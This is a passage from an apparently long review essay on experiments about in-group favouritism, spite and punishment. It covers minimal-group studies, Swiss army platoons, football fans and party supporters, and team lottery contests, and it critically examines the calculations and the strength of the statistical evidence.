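Punishment of insiders may also depend on whether outsiders are present. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* sets out competing predictions for Gitano people, the Roma of Spain. If punishment protects cooperation, insiders who free-ride (take the group's benefits without contributing) should be punished most in all-insider groups, where everyone knows the norm. If shame plays a part, punishment should be higher in mixed groups, because outsiders tend to blame a whole minority for what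 one member does.

The evidence for the image explanation is mixed. As it predicts, McLeish and Oxoby's students were harsher on teammates after hearing what the other team thought of them. But in a 1998 experiment by Marques and colleagues, people who expected to justify their ratings to insiders were much harder on a deviant insider than people who expected to justify them to outsiders. The reverse should have happened if people were mainly worried about what outsiders think.

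If people punish to protect cooperation, they should also punish outsiders when both groups depend on the same project. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, players could contribute to a fund for their local group or to a global one, and they punished insiders and outsiders at similar levels.

The people who punish should differ too. Shinada and colleagues found that the severe punishment came from people who cooperated, whereas studies that Coull and colleagues review found the black sheep effect mainly among people who identified strongly with the group. In their own experiment, 63 psychology students read about four psychotherapists, one of them bad at the job, while a tape played facts about Andorra. Strong identifiers judged the bad therapist more harshly, and their answers to a quiz on the tape suggested that they also thought harder about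 him. The same person may be both a cooperator and a strong identifier, and neither experiment can separate the two.

A simpler explanation is that people expect more of insiders and react to the disappointment. In *Black sheep and expectancy violation*, White participants played a game with a Black or White teammate who helped the team win or lose. They judged White teammates who performed poorly more harshly than Black ones. Disappointment could also explain much of the evidence from games played for money. The Hokkaido cooperators were much more confident than the non-cooperators that a fellow student would return their generosity (6.8 against 4.0 on a nine-point scale). McLeish and Oxoby's proposers offered teammates about 4 lab dollars more than outsiders, so a stingy offer from a teammate stood out.

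### What tips people towards leniency or severity

Observers may punish insiders more harshly when they are sure of guilt. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* cites one earlier study that found this, while Zhang and colleagues list a 2023 paper on uncertainty by Yang and colleagues among the evidence for leniency. But certainty can't be enough, because observers in Papua New Guinea were lenient towards dictators of their own clan who had cheated a fellow member, even though the dictators had no excuse for giving nothing.

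Victims also differ in which group they punish more. In McLeish and Oxoby's experiment, victims were harsher on insiders, while the online players who had lost out on a share of a dollar were harsher on opponents. The ultimatum experiments gave conflicting results.

Expecting to deal with an insider again could make someone punish them more, to reform them, or less, to avoid making an enemy. Neither the Hokkaido experiment nor McLeish and Oxoby's varied whether people expected to meet again. The Hokkaido cooperators knew that the game was over, and McLeish and Oxoby's responders met a new partner every round, so harsher punishment of insiders does not seem to require expecting to play together again. The Hokkaido students may still have expected to meet their classmates again, though.

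The evidence that the punisher's own cooperation matters comes from a single experiment, in 2004. Even there, it seems to have mattered mainly because non-cooperators targeted outsiders. In Shinada's later experiment, where punishing outsiders brought no relative advantage, both cooperating and non-cooperating students were harsher on insiders.

Zhang and colleagues raise the idea that people who pay to punish are harder on insiders, to explain why their results differ from those of another team, which found that children aged 6 to 9 were harder on insiders. This idea also comes largely from one study, by Yudkin and colleagues in 2019. The Hokkaido cooperators and McLeish and Oxoby's responders fit it, but the Swiss observers don't, and neither do the ultimatum players who gave up money to reject outsiders' offers. The black sheep ratings are also hard to reconcile with it, because they cost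 nothing to give and were still harsher on insiders.

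## Arbitrary labels and real ties: what group membership alone does

The experiments with Swiss supporters and villagers in Papua New Guinea cannot show what group membership does by itself, because the supporters had chosen their side and the villagers had been born into theirs. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, the Bristol psychologist Henri Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tried to isolate its effect by using groups that were only labels, so that people had nothing to gain by discriminating and no old hostility to act on. In one of their experiments, described in a review by Hornsey (2008), participants guessed the number of dots on a page, and the experimenters then told them that they were "overestimators" or "underestimators". Participants favoured their own group when handing out real rewards and penalties.

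This result surprised people because psychologists had mostly studied groups with something to fight over. Muzafer Sherif had divided boys at a summer camp into teams and set them against each other in competitions that only one team could win. Tajfel and Turner (1979) argued that such open conflict is often enough to make people discriminate but isn't necessary, and cited the 1971 experiments as evidence.

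In experiments of this type, each participant divides money between two other people, knowing only which group each belongs to. A participant who gives 130 of 200 points to an insider and 70 to an outsider earns as much as one who divides them evenly. A very slight preference could therefore produce the bias, and so could a guess about what the experimenter hopes to see. The task also can't distinguish kindness toward insiders from hostility toward outsiders, because every extra point for the insider is one less for the outsider.

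In 1978 John Turner, Tajfel's co-author, tested whether people still favour their own group when doing so costs them money. His participants divided money between two other people and also between themselves and one other person. They favoured their own group at their own expense only if they had first divided money between two other people.

### Klee, Kandinsky and a price for kindness

In *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (2008), the economists Chen and Li measured the bias in games where it cost players money. They showed students at the University of Michigan five pairs of paintings, each with one by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky, and divided them by preference into a Klee group and a Kandinsky group. Each group then had ten minutes on a chat program to work out together which artist had painted each of two more pictures. This main version had 237 students, and another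 133 played the same games without hearing anything about groups.

Chen and Li began by repeating the free division with real money. Students divided tokens almost equally between two people from the same group. When one was an insider and the other an outsider, the insider got about two thirds.

The students then played two-person games that paid them a cent per token. In most of the 24 games, player A either chose a fixed outcome or let player B choose between two pairs of payoffs. In five games, A had no decision to make. Most students said what they would do with an insider and what they would do with an outsider.

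From player B's choices, Chen and Li estimated how much weight *w* a student puts on the other player's money, assuming that the student values an outcome at

*w* × (A's payoff) + (1 − *w*) × (B's payoff)

The weight can depend on whether B has more or less than A.

| Weight on A's payoff | A is an insider | No groups | A is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B has more than A** | 0.474 | 0.427 | 0.323 |
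| **B has less than A** | −0.008 | −0.049 | −0.112 |

In one game B could take 800 tokens and leave A with nothing, or take 400 and leave A with 400. The equal split is worth 400 to B whatever the weight *w*, because both payoffs are the same. Taking everything is worth (1 − *w*) × 800, which is 421 if A is an insider, 458 if there are no groups and 542 if A is an outsider. Taking everything is therefore worth more in all three cases, but only slightly more when A is an insider. People don't always choose the option with the higher value, and the model assumes that they do so more often when the difference is larger. In the experiment, 56% took everything when A was an insider, 64% when there were no groups and 77% when A was an outsider.

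The weights also imply how many tokens a student would give up to change someone else's earnings. A student who is well ahead would give up as much as 90 tokens to raise an insider's earnings by 100, but 75 when there are no groups and 48 for an outsider. A student who is behind would pay up to 10 tokens to take 100 from a richer outsider, and less than 1 to do the same to a richer insider. Chen and Li summarise these differences as 47% more charity and 93% less envy towards insiders. The reduction in envy is small in absolute terms because there was little envy to begin with.

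Students were also 19 percentage points more likely to reward an insider than an outsider who had treated them well, and 13 points less likely to punish an insider who had treated them badly. In one set of games, A could leave both players with 750 tokens or take 800 and leave B with 200. B could then wipe out A's 800. When this cost B 50 tokens, 33% did it to an outsider and 19% to an insider. When it cost B all 200, 14% did it to an outsider and 5% to an insider. McLeish and Oxoby's responders had instead been harsher on teammates, and Chen and Li suggest that the effect of group identity on punishment depends on the game.

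### Kinder to insiders, or colder to outsiders?

Chen and Li calculated that each student, averaged over every possible partner, would have earned 513 tokens with an insider, 503 when there were no groups and 484 with an outsider. The 19-token loss with outsiders is statistically significant, while the 10-token gain with insiders is not. Compared with having no groups, the labels worsened how students treated outsiders more than they improved how students treated insiders. This agrees with the result in Rome, where students treated a stranger much like an insider as long as nobody had mentioned groups.

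Students mostly just showed outsiders less goodwill. The weight of 0.323 is still well above zero, and students still gave up money to help outsiders. The clearest example of the reduced goodwill is a game in which B got 400 tokens either way and chose whether A got 400 or 750, so being generous was free but left B with less than A. Students withheld the extra 350 tokens from 30% of insiders, 45% of outsiders, and 33% of partners when there were no groups.

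In the main version, only 39% of students made choices that depended on the partner's group. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, argue from newer experiments that a person's tendency to be biased may explain more than the history or nature of the division between the groups. If so, the average effect of a label averages over a minority who respond to it and many who ignore it.

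### Whether the label is enough

Chen and Li also grouped some students by having them draw a maize or blue slip from a stack of envelopes, and these students behaved no differently from those grouped by taste in painting. Removing the chat made students feel about one point less attached to their group on a ten-point scale, but it reliably changed their behaviour in only one of the 24 games. When Chen and Li removed both the chat and the free division, 56% of students treated insiders and outsiders differently, a larger share than in the full version (*p* = 0.06). They suspect that the effect of a label fades during an hour-long session, or that people who have already favoured insiders for free feel less need to do it at their own expense.

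Chen and Li conclude that dividing people into groups is enough to create a bias. I would put this a little less strongly for the comparisons between versions of the experiment, since each version had only 32 or 64 students and a moderate difference could easily have been missed. They also report that Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini had seen no reliable effect of a bare label in a prisoner's dilemma, and that Eckel and Grossman had found that a team label alone didn't overcome self-interest when people paid into a common fund.

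Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari proposed in 2000 that people favour insiders because they expect insiders to favour them. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated more with insiders when both moved at the same time. The difference disappeared when players moved first and believed that the partner would respond. If affection for insiders were the cause, the difference should have remained. A player who can directly encourage the partner to cooperate doesn't have to rely on a vague expectation that group members look after one another.

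*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis, partly supports this. On average, people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders by 0.32 standard deviations. If choices are roughly normally distributed, someone dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than someone dealing with an outsider about 59 times in 100. The difference was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player's result depends on what the others do, and 0.19 where it does not, as in dictator games. It was also larger when both players knew each other's group than when only one did, and when they moved at the same time. Expectations can explain all of these patterns, but they cannot easily explain the 0.19, since a dictator has nothing to expect from the recipient.

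The meta-analysis attributes the gap in cooperation to favouring insiders, not to treating outsiders badly. Chen and Li's comparison with students who had no groups suggests the opposite, but it is one experiment, while the meta-analysis covers many. Both results depend on what counts as neutral.

### Three weeks in a platoon

Economists studied officers in the Swiss army to see what real ties add to the effect of an arbitrary label. New officers from every branch spend four weeks together in a training programme, and the army assigns them to platoons at random. By the third week, platoon members have spent every working day together, and they also spend more of their free time with each other than with officers from other platoons. The platoons don't compete for marks or anything else.

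*The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions* (Goette, Huffman and Meier, 2012) compared 228 officers grouped by platoon with 230 grouped by the last digit of their social security number, which is random and meaningless. Each officer knew only which group the other player came from. The officers also knew that the results would arrive by post after the course, when everyone had gone home, so nobody could repay a favour or take revenge. The researchers had published preliminary results from platoons in 2006.

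The officers first played the same prisoner's dilemma as in Schiller and colleagues' experiment. About half cooperated with an outsider, whether the groups were based on digits or platoons. About 60% cooperated with someone who shared their digit and about 70% with someone from their platoon. Only the platoon effect is statistically significant, and the difference between the two effects is not (*p* = 0.20). Officers also expected more cooperation between insiders, and the gap in these expectations was about twice as large for platoons as for digit groups. Real ties apparently increased cooperation with insiders without reducing cooperation with outsiders.

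The other officers were observers. Each could spend up to 10 of their 70 points on punishing a player, and again each point spent took 3 points away from that player. The table shows how group membership changed the punishment of players who had kept their points.

| | Groups by digit | Platoons |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheat is an insider instead of an outsider** | about 1.5 points less | no difference |
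| **Victim is an insider instead of an outsider** | no difference | about 1.4 points more |

When groups were only arbitrary labels, observers punished offenders from their own group less, whichever group the victim belonged to. In platoons, whose members had real ties, observers punished more when the victim was from their own group, but they were no more lenient toward offenders from it. Real ties therefore changed the kind of bias rather than just strengthening it, so an economist who had studied only arbitrary groups would have predicted the wrong bias.

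Goette and colleagues suggest that empathy explains the difference, because observers who have spent three weeks with a comrade feel the comrade's loss more sharply and so punish more harshly. The empathy observers normally feel for a comrade disappears if the comrade cheats, and in earlier brain-imaging experiments some people even seemed to enjoy seeing a cheat suffer. But Goette and colleagues didn't measure empathy. Their experiment also had only about thirty observers for each combination of groups, and the evidence that the victim's group mattered more in platoons than in digit groups is not strong (*p* = 0.08).

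Goette and colleagues think their results could explain why experiments disagree, because Chen and Li used labels and found leniency while the clans in Papua New Guinea had real ties. The comparison works well for the victim's group, which mattered a great deal to the villagers, but less well for leniency. Goette and colleagues describe the villagers as punishing insiders and outsiders equally hard, whereas Chen and Li and *Beware of the Others?* describe them as more lenient towards insiders. The football and party supporters in Switzerland were also lenient towards insiders, and unlike the platoons, they had a rival.

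### Helping one's own without hurting anyone

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv designed a game in 2008 to separate loyalty to one's own group from hostility to another. It has two groups of three players, and each player either keeps some money or pays it into one of two pools. Both pools benefit the player's own group equally, but one also takes money from the other group. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the game with these amounts, in euros.

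| One player's choice | That player | Each teammate | Each opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the money** | +40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Harmless pool** | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| **Harmful pool** | +20 | +20 | −20 |

A player always earns 20 euros more by keeping the money than by paying it into a pool. But each 40-euro payment brings the group 60 euros, so the group does best if everyone pays.

Suppose one red player keeps the money, one pays into the harmless pool and one pays into the harmful pool. In the blue group, one player keeps the money and two pay into the harmless pool. Each red player gets 40 euros from red's two payments, and the one who kept the money has another 40, so red ends with 40, 40 and 80. Each blue player also gets 40 from blue's two payments but loses 20 because of red's harmful payment, so blue ends with 20, 20 and 60. If the red player who chose the harmful pool had chosen the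 harmless one, red would still have had 160 euros in total, and blue would have had 160 instead of 100.

Each player ends with nothing if all six choose the harmful pool, 40 if all six keep their money, and 60 if all six choose the harmless pool.

An older version of the game leaves out the harmless pool, so players can help their group only by harming the other. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv compared the two versions using groups they had created in the laboratory. Without a harmless pool, about 30% of choices went to the harmful one. With it, only about 6% did, and more people paid in overall. So most people who chose the harmful pool in the older version probably did so to help their teammates. A later experiment with repeated rounds had the same result, even for groups that had built up a history of conflict by first playing several rounds with only the harmful pool.

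The game is a limited measure of spite because someone who has decided to pay for their teammates can harm the other group at no extra cost. The 6% is therefore the share of people who harm the other group when it is free, and perhaps fewer would pay to do it.

### Fans, party supporters and the far right

People in laboratory groups have no reason to dislike each other, so Weisel and Böhm repeated the game online with real groups. The 395 participants were football fans who supported Borussia Dortmund, Schalke, Cologne or Leverkusen. Each fan joined two fellow supporters against three fans of their own club, of a club with no special rivalry with theirs, or of their club's arch-rival.

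More fans paid into a pool when they could do so without harm (83%) than when the harmful pool was the only one (58%). With both pools available, 56% chose the harmless one and 23% the harmful one. That 23% is about four times the share in the earlier laboratory experiments. Those experiments had lacked hatred between the groups, but hatred can't explain why the fans chose the harmful pool about as often against supporters of their own club as against supporters of their arch-rival. They may have wanted to win against any opponent, or may not have thought very hard. Weisel and Böhm paid only six of the 395 fans, so paying into a pool cost a fan about 30 cents on average.

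Another version replaced the harmful pool with one that also gave each opponent 20 euros, at no cost to anyone, so the unfriendly choice was now to withhold help. Here the rivalry did matter, and 60 percent of fans facing the arch-rival chose the pool that helped only their own side. Weisel and Böhm count this as outgroup hate. That seems a strong term for declining to help, but the choice does leave the rivals 60 euros poorer than they could have been.

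Weisel and Böhm then ran the same games with 1,550 German students who supported one of four mainstream parties. Their opponents were supporters of the student's own party, of its usual coalition partner, of a party from the other camp, or of the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party that mainstream supporters regarded as morally unacceptable. Rivalry between mainstream parties again affected only whether students helped. But when the opponents were NPD supporters, about half of the students who paid in chose the pool that harmed the opponents, and when the choice was about helping, 85% of those who paid in withheld help.

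Weisel and Böhm suggest that people may find it easier to withhold a benefit than to do harm because most people judge a harmful act more severely than a failure to act. They also mention research on status in which harming outsiders makes a person look less admirable but more dominant, while helping outsiders makes the person look both less admirable and less dominant.

### When people pay to harm outsiders

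In 1999, Marilynn Brewer reviewed forty years of psychological research and concluded that attachment to one's own group comes first and that hostility to others doesn't have to follow. The officers' behavior fits this well, since as observers they treated cooperative outsiders no worse than cooperative insiders, whether the groups were based on platoons or digits. But the football and party supporters in Switzerland paid to harm cooperative rivals.

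The supporters differed from the officers in several ways, most obviously in having a rival. Goette, Huffman and colleagues (2010), in *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment*, tested the effect of rivalry more directly by studying 525 Swiss officers in randomly assigned platoons, with and without competition between the platoons. Without competition, officers cooperated more with their own platoon and paid to punish people who had defected. With cues of competition, antisocial motives appeared alongside the altruistic ones, which Goette, Huffman and colleagues (2012), in *Competition Between Organizational Groups*, call "a dark side of group membership". Antisocial punishment usually means paying to harm people who have cooperated.

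The army assigned the officers to platoons at random, so they can't have started out disliking each other. This suggests that group members don't need a long history of grievances to pay to harm outsiders, and that competition may be enough. History and moral disagreement probably add to this willingness, as the reaction to the NPD suggests. Feeling worse off than the other group might too. Weisel and Böhm say it has made people choose the harmful pool even when the groups were arbitrary.

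## Four against four: spending in team contests

When platoons compete, an officer can still leave members of the other platoon alone, but a player in a team contest can't help their own side without hurting the other, because spending that raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2007), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, ran such contests with students at the University of Nottingham. Teams of four spent about twice as much as people who fought alone. The extra spending could come from hostility that groups bring out or from loyalty to teammates.

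### A lottery between two sides

In each round, every player received 1,000 points and could buy any number of contest tokens at one point each, keeping whatever they didn't spend. A wheel on the screen then determined the winning side. Each side's chance of winning was its share of all the tokens bought, so a side with 600 tokens against 400 had a 60% chance. Every member of the winning side received 1,000 points, including members who had bought nothing, and nobody got back the points they had spent on tokens.

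The sides stayed the same for 20 rounds. Players saw how much each teammate had spent, but only the total for the other side. Thirty points were worth a penny, so a prize was worth about 33 pence. Students took home £7.83 on average.

One student faced another in 14 contests (the 1:1 treatment), a lone student faced a team of four in 11 (1:4), and two teams of four faced each other in 8 (4:4). A further treatment let teammates fine one another, which raised spending much more.

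To see what a self-interested player should do, let *X* be the number of tokens the player's side buys and *Y* the number the other side buys. The player's side wins with probability *X*/(*X* + *Y*), and one more token raises that probability by about *Y*/(*X* + *Y*)². The player gains 1,000 times this amount and pays 1 point, so it is worth buying tokens until

1000 × *Y*/(*X* + *Y*)² = 1

The other side's players face the same equation with *X* and *Y* swapped. Both equations can hold only if *X* = *Y*. The condition then becomes 1000/(4*X*) = 1, so each side buys 250 tokens. If each side had bought only 100, another token would be worth 2.5 points, and a player would gain by buying it. When each side has bought 250, another token is worth just under the 1 point it costs.

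Team size does not appear in the equation because each member of a team of four receives the same 1,000 points for winning as a lone player and pays the same price for a token. Another token is therefore worth buying only while the team's total is below 250. If three teammates have bought 100 between them, the fourth should buy 150, and if they have already bought 250, the fourth should buy none. The equilibrium fixes the team's total but not how much each member buys. The equilibrium is also the same in every round, because a selfish player should buy no extra tokens in the last round, whatever happened before, and so gains nothing by building a reputation in earlier rounds.

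Team size doesn't affect the team's equilibrium total only because the total prize grows with the team. If four winners had to split 1,000 points, each would gain 250 and the team's equilibrium total would fall to 62.5. The review *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta 2015; journal version 2018) describes the winners as splitting the prize, but its prediction of a quarter of the prize is correct for the rule that Abbink and colleagues used.

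### What the players spent

The table shows the average number of tokens per side.

| | Equilibrium | All 20 rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lone player** | 250 | 498 | 448 against a lone player, 347 against a team |
| **Team of four** | 250 | 1,035 | 642 against a team, 612 against a lone player |

The averages for all 20 rounds combine sides that faced one opponent with sides that faced four. The type of opponent made no reliable difference to what a side spent. Lone players spent about 512 in the 1:1 treatment, and teams spent about 1,022 in the 4:4 treatment.

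A team's 1,035 tokens come to about 259 per member, roughly half of what a lone player bought. Teams still spent more in total than lone players because four people were paying.

Whether team contests are more wasteful than individual ones depends on the measure. Economists often measure waste by rent dissipation, which is total spending as a share of the prize's value. Two individuals competing for a prize of 1,000 points spent about 1,025 between them, so they would have done better on average if neither had spent anything. Two teams of four spent about 2,045 points competing for a prize worth 4,000 in total to the four winners. Rent dissipation was therefore about 100% between individuals and 51% between teams, although theory predicts 50% and 12.5%. Team contests used up twice as many points in total and exceeded the prediction by more, but they wasted less per person and per point of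 prize.

Spending fell as players gained experience. In the 1:1 treatment, lone players spent 107 points less in the second half than in the first, and then levelled off. In the 4:4 treatment, teams spent 459 points less in the second half, and their spending was still falling between rounds 11–15 and rounds 16–20. The difference between the two treatments is statistically significant over all 20 rounds (*p* = 0.001) but not over the last five (*p* = 0.127).

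The samples are small. Members of opposing sides react to one another for 20 rounds, so each pair of sides counts as one observation, and the 4:4 treatment has only eight observations from 64 students. The 1:4 treatment gives better evidence that the difference lasts, because it compares a team with its own opponent. In the last five rounds of that treatment, teams spent 77% more than the lone player (*p* = 0.012).

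Twenty rounds may also be too few for spending to settle. In the journal version, *Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game* (2010), Abbink and colleagues still concluded that groups spend substantially more than individuals and that both spend more than the equilibrium amount.

Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2011), in *Rent seeking in groups*, also found overspending, whether individuals faced individuals, groups faced groups or individuals faced groups. Sheremeta lists eleven more papers in which teams overspent. He also reports that people competing alone spent 72% more than the equilibrium in the median of 30 experiments. The lone players in Nottingham exceeded that median, spending about 100% more than the equilibrium.

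### Who pays within a team

Spending varied widely within teams. In the last five rounds of the 4:4 treatment, the lowest spender in a team spent only 12% as much as the highest. The same people tended to remain the top spenders, and Abbink and colleagues compare them to activists. In the 1:4 treatment, the top spender in a team spent about as much as the lone opponent.

Members of teams that faced other teams also seem to have paid more attention to their teammates than to their rivals. A team's top spender tended to spend more after a round in which another member had spent a lot. The others tended to spend more when their least generous teammate had spent more. The rival team's spending in the previous round had little connection with anyone's next choice. By contrast, two lone players facing each other followed one another's spending closely.

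This pattern looks more like people matching their teammates' effort than retaliating against the other team, since people who mainly wanted to retaliate should have reacted to what that team did. However, the evidence consists of correlations in eight pairs of teams, and a steady dislike of the other team wouldn't show up as a reaction to its latest choice.

### Does overspending show spite?

Players who care only about money should never buy more than 250 tokens, whatever they expect the other side to spend. Their best reply to an opponent who buys 250 is also 250, and their best reply to any other number is lower. Against 498 tokens a selfish lone player should buy about 208, and against a team that spends 1,035 a selfish team member should buy none. Expecting the other side to spend heavily is therefore a reason to spend less. Players who overspend must be motivated by something other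 than self-interest or have failed to work out the odds.

The following calculation, which is not from Abbink and colleagues, shows how much spite or loyalty it would take to explain the spending. Suppose a player values a point for each teammate at *a* of their own points, and a point for each rival at −*s*. If *a* is 1, the player cares about a teammate's money as much as their own, and if *s* is 1, they would pay a point to take a point from a rival.

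In a 4:4 contest, one more token raises the team's chance of winning a little and lowers the other team's by the same amount. To the player, the whole prize is then worth

- 1,000 for their own share
- 3*a* × 1,000 for the three teammates' shares
- 4*s* × 1,000 for keeping the prize from four rivals

The token still costs 1 point. The steps that gave 250 before now give a team total of

250 × (1 + 3*a* + 4*s*)

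In a 1:1 contest there are no teammates and only one rival, so the result is 250 × (1 + *s*).

If every player cares about teammates as much as about themselves and has no spite (*a* = 1, *s* = 0), a team would spend 1,000, almost exactly what teams actually spent. A team that decided jointly would spend the same amount to maximize its earnings, because it would be competing for a single prize of 4,000. However, loyalty can't explain why lone players spent twice the equilibrium amount.

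If spite alone explains why lone players spent 498, then *s* is about 1, which means a lone player wants only to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. If team members felt the same spite towards each of four rivals, a team would spend about 1,240, more than teams actually spent. The gap is larger in the last five rounds, when lone players spent 448. That implies an *s* of about 0.8, which predicts that a team would spend 1,040, but teams spent 642. Teams' higher spending is therefore no evidence that people are more spiteful in teams than alone.

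In the 1:4 contests, the teams outspent the lone players by 118%. If spite were the only extra motive, the lone players should have spent more, because a lone player's victory takes the prize from four people and a team's victory takes it from one. The table compares the predictions of several motives with the results. Its last column divides the team's spending by the lone player's when the two face each other.

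| Motive | 1:1, per player | 4:4, per team | 1:4, team ÷ lone player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money only** | 250 | 250 | 1.0 |
| **Spite only** (*s* = 1) | 500 | 1,250 | 0.4 |
| **Loyalty only** (*a* = 1) | 250 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| **Joy of winning worth 1,000 points** | 500 | 500 | 1.0 |
| **Joy of winning and some loyalty** (*a* = 0.7) | 500 | 1,025 | 2.1 |
| **Buying at random** | 500 | 2,000 | 4.0 |
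| **Observed, all rounds** | 512 | 1,022 | 2.2 |

Joy of winning is the value a player places on winning itself, on top of the money. Sheremeta cites his earlier work as evidence that it explains part of the overspending between individuals. If winning is worth an extra 1,000 points to players, and they value a teammate's point at 0.7 of their own, the predictions match all three observations well. Letting all three motives vary freely gives much the same answer, with a spite weight close to zero.

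This fit is limited evidence because the calculation assumes that players are indifferent to risk, expect the equilibrium and all have the same weights, and that spite grows with the number of rivals. The last assumption matters most. If the wish to see the other side lose doesn't depend on how many people are on it, that wish has exactly the same effect on spending as joy of winning, even if it is quite hostile.

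The assumption of equal weights is clearly false. If teammates differed in loyalty and followed the formula, the most loyal one would buy all the tokens and the others none. The large and lasting differences in spending within the Nottingham teams partly fit this prediction, though few people seem to have left all the buying to one teammate.

Mistakes could also explain much of the spending above 250 tokens. A lone player who picked a number at random between 0 and 1,000 would buy 500 tokens on average, nearly the same as the actual players. A team of four has more room for error, because its members have 4,000 points between them and need to buy only 250 tokens. Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam, whose experiment comes next, cite work by Baik and colleagues in which the size of the endowment affected spending even when theory predicted no effect. The drop in spending over the rounds fits with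 players learning from mistakes, especially in teams. But by the last five rounds spending had stopped falling and was still well above 250 tokens, so if mistakes are the explanation, the players must have stopped learning early.

In every experiment on group size that Sheremeta reviews, the larger team was more likely to win, even where theory favoured the smaller one because its members have less reason to free-ride. In a 1989 experiment by Rapoport and Bornstein, members of a team of five each contributed less than members of a team of three, but the team of five still won more often. Loyalty, spite and errors all help to explain this advantage. A larger team has more people who might care about one another and more who might overspend by mistake.

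### Naming the other side's race

In *Identity and Group Conflict*, Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam (2016) tested whether spending depends on who the opponents are. Amartya Sen had argued that conflict escalates when people become aware of a real identity, such as race or religion, but not when they only share a category, such as shoe size. The experiment used 216 students at the University of East Anglia. Three East Asian students always faced three White students for 20 rounds, under the same kind of lottery as in Nottingham. Each player received 60 units a round, each winner received 40, and equilibrium spending was 10 units per group.

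The three versions differed only in what the students heard about the groups. In the first, they heard nothing about who was in them. In the second, the groups were called green and blue. In the third, they heard that everyone in their own group was of one race and everyone in the other group was of the other race. Each version had twelve pairs of groups.

| | Average spending per group | Share of choices to spend nothing |
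|---|---|---|
| **No information** | 34.9 | 24% |
| **Colour label** | 38.0 | 26% |
| **Race** | 46.0 | 17% |

Groups spent 32% more when they knew about race than when they knew nothing. About 12 of those points came from more people spending something, and about 20 came from spenders spending more. The increase came from women in both racial groups. East Asian and White students did not differ reliably.

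Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that both of Sen's claims were right. The evidence for an effect of race is moderate, because the simplest test comparing the pairs of groups gives *p* = 0.083 and a group-level regression gives *p* = 0.061. The evidence that colours have no effect is weaker. Spending was higher with colours than with no information, and with only twelve pairs per version the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Students in the first version also had a team and an opponent, so colours may have added little to an existing division.

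Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show whether naming race made students more loyal or more hostile. In groups of three the formula becomes 10 × (1 + 2*a* + 3*s*), so the rise from 34.9 to 46.0 could come from an increase of 0.55 in *a*, an increase of 0.37 in *s*, or smaller increases in both. They compared their 32% increase with increases of 8% and 26% in experiments where identity raised contributions to a common fund and helping one's group harmed nobody. They take the gap as a sign that hostility added something. They concede that the comparison isn't like for like, and the gap between 26% and 32% could easily be chance.

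They also checked whether groups that knew about race reacted more sharply when the other group had spent a lot, and found no reliable difference.

Even students who cared as much about their teammates' money as about their own would have spent only 30 units per group. Groups spent more than this in all three versions, so loyalty to teammates' earnings can't fully explain the spending in this experiment. Joy of winning, mistakes or hostility could explain the rest. Students had plenty of room for mistakes, since each had six times as much to spend as the equilibrium required from the entire group. The case for hostility is a little stronger when race was known, because mistakes and ordinary joy of winning should have been much the same in all three versions. But students might also have enjoyed winning more when it was a win for their race.

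### Measuring loyalty and hostility separately

Two economic theories suggest why loyalty and hostility are so hard to tell apart. Konrad and Morath (2012), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict*, found that a range of combinations of the two could survive evolution when groups fight, because more altruism towards insiders can make up for less spite towards outsiders. The Nottingham formula has the same trade-off, because a team that spends 1,035 could have an *a* of 1.05 and no spite, or an *s* of 0.79 and no loyalty. Cheikbossian (2021), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*, also models contests between groups, but offers an evolutionary explanation only for favouritism towards insiders.

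One way to address this is to measure people's motives in another game before the contest begins. In a follow-up experiment, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) used a prisoner's dilemma to measure how pro-social each participant was before putting them into a conflict. They concluded that parochial altruism drives conflict between groups and that their design rules out competing explanations. But every token spent in a lottery contest both helps the player's own side and hurts the other, so a strongly loyal player with no wish to hurt anyone would behave the same way.

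Sheremeta leans towards loyalty as the motive. He reports that most studies find altruism towards insiders, while hostile behaviour towards outsiders is less common, and he cites several studies in which the people who paid for their group's fight were mostly pro-social. He also cites a review in which Yamagishi and Mifune call the evidence for parochial altruism mixed. If generous people do most of the fighting, spite seems unlikely to be the main motive, though someone can be generous to insiders and spiteful to outsiders.

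A 2023 conference paper, *Intergroup Conflict as a By-Product of Parochial Prosociality*, also hypothesizes that conflicts can start and escalate because people care about prosperity and fairness within their own group, and that outsiders get hurt as a side effect. This corresponds to a positive *a* and an *s* of zero.

Contests may not be the best place to test that hypothesis, because the same spending helps insiders and harms outsiders. Researchers can instead measure the two in separate decisions, as Weisel and Böhm did by offering a harmless pool alongside the harmful one. The Max Planck Society's *How group loyalty and helpfulness determine our conflict behavior* (2025) describes a newer method for measuring the two tendencies independently. The researchers found that they are related and that both affect behaviour in conflicts between groups, so loyalty alone is probably not a full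 explanation. They also found that people's attitudes to other groups are more flexible than earlier work had assumed, and depend on how threatening the other group seems. The Nottingham lottery involved little threat, because neither side could take anything the other already held.

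## Punishing teammates who will not fight

In the fifth version of the Nottingham contest, two teams of four competed for the usual 1,000 points for each member of the winning team, but members could also fine teammates, giving up 1 point for every 3 they took away. In the last five rounds, these teams spent 1,530 points each on tokens, compared with 642 for teams without fines. The equilibrium was 250.

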